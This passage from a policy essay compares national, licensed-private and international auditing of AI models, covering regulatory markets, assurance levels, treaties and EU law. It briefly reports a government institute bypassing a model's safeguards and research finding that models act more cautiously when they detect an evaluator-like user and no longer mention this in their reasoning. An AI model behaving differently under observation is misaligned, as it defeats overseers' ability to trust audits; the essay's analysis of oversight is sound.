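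The testing of GPT-5.5 shows how little a tester can do without such powers. UK AISI took six hours to develop one method of bypassing the model's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its defences, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from verifying the final setup. The model was already on sale. An authority with the power to block a release could have insisted on a working version and tested it first.

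Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out legislation. There is a reasonable case for the system, because a government can start testing without waiting for a law, learn what access it needs, and write better rules afterwards. Developers also know that officials have other ways to apply pressure, as Anthropic found in June. But a government that relies on such pressure can treat similar companies differently. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the American arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in private.

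The better reply is to give the testers legal powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute has asked for a British regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to general-purpose models.

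### Standards that outsiders cannot see

When an audit uses a secret standard, outsiders can't tell whether the pass mark was strict, whether the test measured the right thing, or whether two developers got the same treatment. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing AI by "secret, voluntary rules", and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, said that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work.

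Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models on leaked test questions and attackers could use a detailed report of a model's weaknesses. But the government could still publish which developers it expects to take part, who runs the review and what happens after a bad result, without revealing any test questions.

It could also let trusted outsiders check the secret part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and take no money from the developers. The centres would be less independent of the government, because they work under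 contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, would rather have a civilian agency do the work so that people can see and question it.

Secrecy especially weakens the argument that voters can hold a government to account for its audits. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked in January which recent models UK AISI had received before release, Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting. MPs could at least ask the question and publish the complaint, but voters can hardly judge a government on tests they never hear about. Political control also carries risks. The US president, for instance,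 can dismiss the cabinet secretary responsible for the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models.

### Products in use

Central testers also see little of what happens after a release. If the CV-screening tool ranked women below equally qualified men because of its scoring formula or an employer's instructions, neither UK AISI nor the NSA, which is looking for hacking skills, would notice.

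The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised a similar problem in the Commons in May. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, she pointed out that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The government said in the same exchange that other regulations apply to AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets it bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content.

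That is a fair answer, because a state has more than one authority. An equality regulator can investigate an employer without knowing the model's weights, and a data protection authority can ask what happened to the applicants' CVs. But these authorities usually need a complaint or some other reason to investigate, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software scored other people. Even the hundreds of testers that Stein and colleagues recommend could not visit every workplace that uses such a tool, and under their second step, the need for so many audits is a reason to bring in private firms.

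## The case for private auditors licensed by the state

Some people want the government to decide what AI systems have to achieve and to license private organisations to check them. They argue that governments cannot hire experts fast enough to examine every model and product, and that nobody should trust companies to audit themselves. Licensed firms could audit the thousands of employers that public inspectors would never reach, and a firm that passed discriminatory tools would lose its licence.

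In the United States, such a private body is often called an independent verification organisation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes these organisations as assessors that certify models against specific claims or requirements. It also lists alternatives, such as a single semi-independent testing body or outsiders who work inside AI companies. Recent state laws, including those of California, Illinois and Virginia, deal with outside assessment in different ways.

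### How a regulatory market works

The best-developed version of the idea is the regulatory market. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) builds on a proposal the pair first posted in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate. They argue that legislators can't write technical rules as fast as AI changes. Industry standards bodies can, they argue, but this leaves engineers to decide questions that voters should control, such as what counts as discrimination.

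In a regulatory market, the government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group without justification. Businesses and non-profits then apply for licences to act as private regulators, and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome. For the CV-screening tool, one applicant might send matched pairs of CVs through the software, while another might analyse whom employers actually hired.

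The law requires each company to hire a licensed regulator, but the company chooses which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they don't compete on leniency, because they all have to achieve the outcome the government sets to keep their licences. The government checks the results, for example by testing a sample of a regulator's clients, and can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or withdraw it.

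Besides auditing its clients, a private regulator could write detailed rules for them and fine them. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will attract investment in new methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's automated decisions. They doubt governments would take the financial risks needed to invent such tools.

They also apply the idea to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needs a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose work justifies high confidence that the model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. The experts would define "high confidence" and revise the definition as attacks improve.

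A private regulator could hold licences in several countries without those countries having to agree on a common rule. In one example, seven regulators check facial recognition software. Some examine the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels that work like juries. Each country licenses the methods it trusts, and a software company picks a regulator whose licences cover the countries where it wants to sell.

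### A board to keep the standards current

A government that licenses auditors needs a way to tell a good audit from a bad one. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards are both insufficient and harmful, because they multiply, contradict one another and stay in use after the technology has changed. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to interpret and produce images. An audit standard written for the original version would have been useless by the end of 2023.

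A model can also become more dangerous without changing. One that can write programs may pose no biological risk today, but may pose one later, when software for designing organisms has improved. Numerical limits also give companies a reason to stop just below them, and public test questions can end up in a model's training data.

Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a permanent board to write and revise audit methods, similar to the boards that set accounting standards. Developers, regulators and people harmed by AI systems would take part. The board could impose terms that a single auditor would struggle to get from a client. For example, auditors would examine how the developer collected its data and trained the model, as well as the finished product. Their confidentiality agreements would be public, so that readers would know what an auditor was not allowed to say.

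Auditors would also report a dangerous fault even if the developer fixed it before release. Suppose an auditor gets a model to explain how to grow a virus, and the developer then trains it to refuse that question. If the report described only the repaired model, readers would not know that the developer's own tests had missed the problem, and other developers would not learn about the fault.

Developers could still capture the board, since it would need their cooperation. Manheim and colleagues mention that companies have captured standards and regulators in the pharmaceutical industry.

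### What a frontier AI audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of what private auditors would do at a frontier developer. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They count a general-purpose system as "frontier" if it is at most a year behind the best.

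The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. They would also exclude companies that only build on other developers' models, so the software firm behind the CV tool would need a different audit.

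The main change from current practice is that auditors would examine the whole company, not just its released products. For example, when checking the claim about biological weapons, an auditor might correctly find that the public model refuses dangerous requests, even though the developer's staff use an internal version that doesn't. The developer might also loosen a filter the week after the audit, a user might split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces across several chats, or a thief might copy the model's weights and run them without filters.

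Licensed auditors would look at a developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. A developer that can't account for all its computing power may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about. Interviews with staff might reveal that managers routinely waive a safety check that the written policy requires.

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of this work under public oversight. They recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It would set standards with government approval, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. They prefer private auditors partly because governments will already have great power over AI through regulation and national security policy, and leaving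 the audits to others would spread power over AI more widely.

Many of the authors would benefit from this plan because they work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That is a reason to scrutinise their claim that private auditors would do better than public ones, but it matters less for their description of what a thorough audit requires.

### The four assurance levels

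Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from AAL-1 to AAL-4. A higher level supports more confidence in an audit's findings, but it doesn't mean that the company is safer, because an auditor could be very confident that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence in the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Limited: finds glaring problems but largely takes the company's word |
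| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Moderate: finds negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | High: finds most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
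| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and visits at short notice | Very high: finds even fairly small hidden training runs, but not wholly new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor who checks the biological weapons claim might spend three weeks attacking one model and report finding no evidence that it reliably helps people make such weapons. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the developer's own tests and confirm that customers are using the same model the auditor examined. An AAL-3 auditor would follow every large training run and release as it happened, including models that only the developer's staff use.

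Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for all frontier AI. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first audits at this level. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean those that have come within three months of the state of the art in the past year. The White House Accord does not set an assurance level, so a signatory could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring a firm for a brief AAL-1 audit of a single model.

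An AAL-4 audit would have to convince someone who assumes that the company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites without warning, verify what the chips are running and take some hardware apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. Governments would probably have to take part, because the auditors would need legal backing and access to secret information. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

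In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They call these figures very uncertain, but even the highest is small next to the billions spent on building AI, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers.

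### Auditors who compete for clients

An auditor who needs clients has a reason to go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. With so few frontier developers, an AI auditor might be unable to stay below that limit.

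Hadfield and Clark reply that a lenient private regulator would fail to achieve the outcome the government set and lose its licence. This threat works where someone can measure the outcome. A government can count car crashes or send test CVs through a hiring tool. But a careless auditor and a strict one may both have a perfect record on biological weapons until the first attack. The experts who issue the licences would have to judge the auditors' methods instead of their results, as ordinary accreditation already does. Regulatory markets therefore suit the hiring tool much better than the biological weapons claim.

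The threat to withdraw a licence is also less believable when few firms hold one. If only three firms could audit frontier models, withdrawing one firm's licence would leave developers waiting for audits, so the government might hesitate to do it. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI. They want companies to be able to change regulators easily, but that would let a company leave a regulator for being strict as well as for being expensive.

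Hadfield and Clark themselves discuss two earlier failures of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave risky securities good ratings. The agencies were shielded from liability, and no government body formally oversaw them. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation authority relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work and had too little money to supervise it. Hadfield and Clark conclude that governments have to pay for proper oversight. They expect this to be easier in a regulatory market, because officials would watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and those regulators would have a reason to report rivals who cheat.

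That is plausible, but it depends on a government willing to act. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market, assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator before deploying an advanced system. Hadfield and Clark accept that their design can't create the political will.

Someone also has to write the rules on auditors' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and Brundage's organisation AVERI, has published a standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could assess a company while hoping to work there. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor owns part of their organisation, but doesn't expressly forbid a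 competitor from controlling it.

Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 with approval but want stricter rules, including waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company, such as funding from insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes an independent body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. A state that licenses auditors could make such rules a condition of the licence, which is an advantage over letting evaluators write their own.

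### Whether there are enough auditors

The British government has hired more specialists than either METR or Apollo Research, two leading private evaluators, which weakens the claim that governments can't hire fast enough. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. By their count, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while METR has about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK institute's American counterpart has far fewer resources, so a government's ability to hire seems to depend partly on how much it is willing to spend.

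Licensing doesn't create experts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that nobody can audit a part of the work if the audit team lacks the matching role. Few small firms could match every role at a large developer.

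Supporters answer that the work can be shared. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Academics could train as auditors and work part-time. Fathom, which has a co-author on the Brundage paper, points out in its *Congressional Briefing* that independent assessors already examine AI systems in use but have far too few resources. In Europe, the think tank interface wants the AI Office to accredit a network of evaluators, and wants governments to support the market with grants and competitions. These measures could enlarge the pool of auditors, but people still need time to train, and developers compete for the same experts.

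Models are also becoming harder to audit. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. He told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

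If a model can detect tests, it might behave better for an auditor than for ordinary users. Chiodo suggests sampling the model's work when it doesn't detect a test. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Government testers face the same difficulty, so it isn't a reason to prefer them over private auditors, but it limits the assurance any licence can provide.

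Brundage and colleagues propose a better way to deal with the speed of change, which is to have an audit's conclusions expire automatically when the developer makes an important change to the model or its safeguards. Software would check for such changes between audits. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new audit.

### What a licence can hide

A government licence makes an audit look more reliable, which is dangerous if the audit is narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An employer could obey such a law while its hiring tool disadvantaged applicants in ways the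 audit never examined.

Part of the solution is to let auditors follow the evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) called for impartial investigations with no limits on what investigators may examine or how they describe their findings. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be free to widen an audit when they find something unexpected. A company paying a fixed price for a short audit has reasons to resist a wider one.

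People often believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues want every AI audit report to state its assurance level and what the audit did not cover. That would help careful buyers, but many customers will see only that a licensed auditor has approved the model. To deal with poor audits, the non-profit Partnership on AI recommends professional associations that investigate complaints and can remove members from a public register.

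The harm would be greater if passing a licensed firm's audit also protected a developer from lawsuits, as some people have proposed. If criminals used an audited model to make a weapon, the victims might be unable to sue the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

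## The case for audits run by international bodies

Supporters of international audits argue that a national authority's powers stop at the border, but a model's effects can reach any country. A developer can sell access to a model worldwide, and a thief can take a copy of its weights anywhere. If the model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims may live in countries that had no part in auditing the model's safeguards.

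Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) also argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that a government that wants to help its AI industry may relax its rules, and other governments may then relax theirs to keep up. This is a prediction, but it resembles the familiar worry that auditors who compete for clients may lower their standards.

Separate national audits also cost more and can reach different results. The software firm behind the CV-screening tool might pay for one audit in Germany and another in New York, and pass only one of them because the two auditors used different tests for bias. Trager and colleagues expect common rules to save companies the expense of adapting products to each country, and to let governments share scarce expertise. Two of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft, which sells its products around the world and would benefit from such rules. Small countries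 that can't afford their own testers would benefit too.

Supporters of international audits have three designs in mind, and they differ in whom the auditors examine.

| Design | Who is audited | Who does the checking | What follows a failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying states | National AI regulators | An international organisation | Other states restrict trade |
| Inspections under a treaty | Developers and data centres | Public testing institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | The developer's state has to pause the work |
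| Mutual recognition | Companies and products | Approved auditors in each country | Each state applies its own law |

### Auditing states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states. It would work with national regulators to write minimum standards for civilian AI. Each state would put these standards into law and apply them to its companies. The organisation would then check whether the state had adopted the standards and could enforce them.

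An international body would normally audit national regulators rather than test models itself. For the claim about biological weapons, the national regulator would examine the developer's safeguards, and the international auditors would check whether the regulator can demand access to the model, whether its staff understand biology, and what it did the last time a developer failed a test.

The paper sketches a standard under which states would issue three kinds of licence. The first would be required to train or release any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computing, for example 10<sup>24</sup> basic calculations. The second would be for companies that train such models, and the third for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed companies. A state without its own experts could ask the international organisation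 to monitor companies for it, but would still impose any penalties itself.

The closest existing model is in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the national authorities that oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its auditors examine, among other things, a country's aviation laws, how it issues licences and whether it resolves safety problems, and ICAO publishes how well each state complies. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audits or related checks in 187 member states, 97% of those responsible for overseeing aviation safety.

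ICAO can't ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it decides that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies. A country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to fix what the auditors find. Other countries may also help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

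Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over those 75 years, so the figures can't show how much the international system contributed. ICAO's audits also keep finding weaknesses. Its *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* puts states' implementation of its requirements on qualified technical staff at only 63.21%, and qualified AI auditors are even scarcer.

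### Enforcement through trade

States would enforce AI standards through trade, as they enforce aviation standards through landing rights. Certified states would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips and other things needed to build AI.

Sanctions often fail because each country would rather others bore the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept buying AI from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets. They admit the arrangement could break down if one of the largest markets left.

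Some evidence supports tying a treaty to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance did better, as did those with enforcement provisions. World Trade Organization rules would probably allow the trade restrictions as safety or security measures, although how far those rules cover AI is debatable.

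The harder problem is enforcing the restrictions on software. An airport can turn away a plane, but a customs officer can't see someone download a model or tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is more difficult to control and that export rules would have to develop further. The restrictions would work best against large companies that sell openly and worst against open-weight models.

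### Inspections under a treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. A developer could continue past a set amount of training computation only as long as public auditors judged the risk acceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would work only if both the United States and China joined.

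Government AI safety institutes such as UK AISI would be the main auditors. They would set the computing threshold and test models at intervals during development, with grey-box or white-box access. They could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and governance.

If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure the developer paused. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. Inspectors could visit sites routinely or, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows, when another state suspected a breach. Scholefield and colleagues think having an international institution carry out the inspections may help, because rival states would be less suspicious of its findings.

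The proposal goes much further than current US testing, which developers can refuse. But it would rely on evaluations, and Scholefield and colleagues quote UK AISI's statement that these cannot currently certify a system as safe. An institute might have to stop a project worth billions of dollars on evidence that the developer could reasonably dispute, or let it continue without knowing that it was safe.

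The treaty would also leave states with discretion. The paper's summary gives the network of institutes authority to pause development, but its detailed provisions leave enforcement to the states. A government that regarded its leading developer as a national asset might delay the pause, and the other governments would then have to decide how to respond.

### Recognising each other's audits

Under the third design, states would agree on audit methods and on how to accredit auditors, and would then accept one another's results, so no new inspectorate would be needed. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, does this for electrical products. The organisations that test products review each other's work, and countries are not allowed to repeat the tests, which stops a government from using extra tests to keep out foreign goods.

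Under such a system, an accredited auditor in Germany could test the CV tool once and send the results to New York. Companies can already be certified under a shared international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers a company's management system, so New York could not learn from it how the tool scores women.

Governments can share audit results and still set their own pass marks. The two auditors could agree on how to measure the gap between men's and women's scores, while Germany and New York set different limits on how large it may be. If states recognise each other's verdicts as well as their measurements, companies may go to the country with the most lenient auditors. Reviews by auditors from other countries would make that harder, provided the reviewers were willing to criticise a foreign government's auditor.

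For frontier models, recognising other institutes' results may be the only practical option. Scholefield and colleagues note that a safety institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, so institutes elsewhere would have to rely on its results. The British and American institutes showed that they can work together in 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

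### The network of institutes and its joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the body best placed to support mutual recognition. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they confirmed a change of name and mandate after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

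The network had run two joint tests by February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes one of them as a check on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third test, covered in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, was of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. Nine members took part in that test, but the United States did not.

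Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages, including Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. In English, the agents behaved safely about 40% of the time, slightly more often than in the other languages overall. The highest rate of safe behaviour in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the highest rates reached about 99%, though the two exercises used different models and topics.

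The grading models' verdicts differed from those of the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages they were more lenient. An international system that relied on automatic grading to save money would therefore pass some agents that a person would fail.

Britain led the other half, on cyberattacks. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on public hacking benchmarks and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt made almost no difference, but one model became less accurate when the testers made its answers more random. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

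Details like these matter for mutual recognition, because two careful institutes could test the same model and reach different results. In 2026 the network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. Canada's institute has also argued that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as ways around a model's safeguards.

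These are evaluations, not compliance audits. The testers kept the models anonymous and were mainly studying their own methods, so nobody could use the results against a developer. The network has no powers of compulsion, so a developer can refuse to supply a model and a member can ignore another member's findings. The members also have their own aims. In February 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that the American testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

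### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty requires states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures".

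Norway chose to apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so for a private employer in Germany that uses the CV tool, the convention would add little to existing EU law.

The convention would do even less about the claim on biological weapons. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it leaves out national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A dangerous model that a developer had not yet released could therefore fall outside the convention.

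The convention requires each state to set up its own oversight and has no international inspectors. According to EU Monitor, representatives of the states will meet periodically to discuss how to put the convention into practice. They could put pressure on a government at these meetings, but they couldn't demand records from a company or fine it.

The convention has not taken effect either. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Once in force, it would bind the states that ratified it but still leave them to audit themselves.

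### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to allow inspections. Presidents Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Both sides kept controls on chip exports out of these talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

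After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments also promised another exchange in or by November.

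*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the Washington talks, which says Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. But the announcements don't define an AI incident or set a deadline for warning the other side about one, so each government can decide what to report and when.

Neither the dialogue nor the channel can compel anything. The September announcements set no standard that an auditor could check against and provide for no inspections. The channel could still help in an emergency. If a Chinese model accidentally broke into an American power company's computers, a quick call might keep Washington from treating it as an attack, though the Americans would have to take the Chinese explanation on trust.

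### Sovereignty and secrets

Governments rarely want foreign officials to inspect their most important companies. Certifying states rather than companies partly meets this objection, because national regulators keep control of the inspections and each state can choose how to meet the standards. Small states may still feel they have no real choice about joining if staying out means losing access to the largest markets. Trager and colleagues want small states to have seats on the organisation's board alongside the leading AI powers.

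A certification system can only check national audits that exist, and even the leading powers might have trouble qualifying. The United States would fail the licensing standard sketched in the paper today because the federal testing scheme set up in June is voluntary. It would have to change its laws to pass.

A more serious objection to inspections is that they could leak trade secrets. An inspector who learns how a developer trained its model could pass the method to a rival company or government, and a hacker could steal the inspector's notes. Trager and colleagues therefore want national regulators to act as a firewall, so that the international organisation can examine a regulator's work without learning how the model works.

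This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the organisation needs some technical knowledge to write good standards. Suppose a developer finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing. The organisation ought to lower its computing threshold, but the developer's government may not want other countries to know about the discovery. That government could recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, though other states would be less likely to accept it. Trager and colleagues also suggest confidential briefings for a few trusted officials, like those intelligence services give nuclear inspectors, but they expect states will still withhold some information.

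The firewall also has a drawback. The more an international body relies on national regulators to protect secrets, the harder it is for that body to tell when a regulator is protecting its own country's developer.

### Slowness and rival blocs

International bodies also move slowly. Until 2010, ICAO audited its members in a six-year cycle, doing about 40 audits a year. The member states decided this was too long (ICAO 2010), and ICAO switched to continuous monitoring. States can still cause delays, and had ten audits or similar checks postponed between 2022 and 2024. AI standards would have to change much faster than aviation rules. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think a computing threshold may need revising every couple of months, whereas one draft treaty requires states to review it only once a year.

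Trager and colleagues reply that governments can move quickly when they want to. In 1944, 52 governments took little more than a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. They suggest agreeing on the new organisation's structure within six months of a global summit and leaving the detailed standards for later. Governments have since held AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India without creating such an organisation, so the main obstacle seems to be a lack of will.

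Rivalry between the great powers helps to explain this. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council shared more interests on aviation and nuclear power than they do on AI. Each may hope that international monitoring will reveal its rivals' capabilities but fear that it will expose its own. For such reasons, some researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review consider a treaty unrealistic in the near future and would rather strengthen existing organisations and voluntary standards.

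A group of friendly states could start international audits without waiting for other countries to join. They would trust each other with more information and could agree sooner, and a common standard for access to their markets would give other countries a reason to join. Their audits could work well for the CV tool, because its maker wants to sell in as many countries as possible. They would be less effective for the most dangerous models if China stayed out, and countries that had no say in the standards might see them as a trade barrier.

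Trager and colleagues point out that all the great powers share an interest in keeping small groups from using AI to threaten them. The United States and China could both want to stop terrorists from getting AI help with a biological weapon, even while they compete in other areas. They could start with a common test for that danger, which each government would run on its own developers. Neither would have to reveal how its models work, but each would still need a reason to believe the other's results.

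## How European Union law divides the work

The EU's AI Act divides the checking among companies, private certifiers, national authorities and the European Commission. Most companies that sell high-risk systems will assess their own products, certifiers will examine a few, and national authorities can investigate any of them after sale. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year.

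The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026, in amendments usually called the AI Omnibus. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. According to the opening recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the EU delayed the rules because the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment.

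### Who checks a high-risk system before sale

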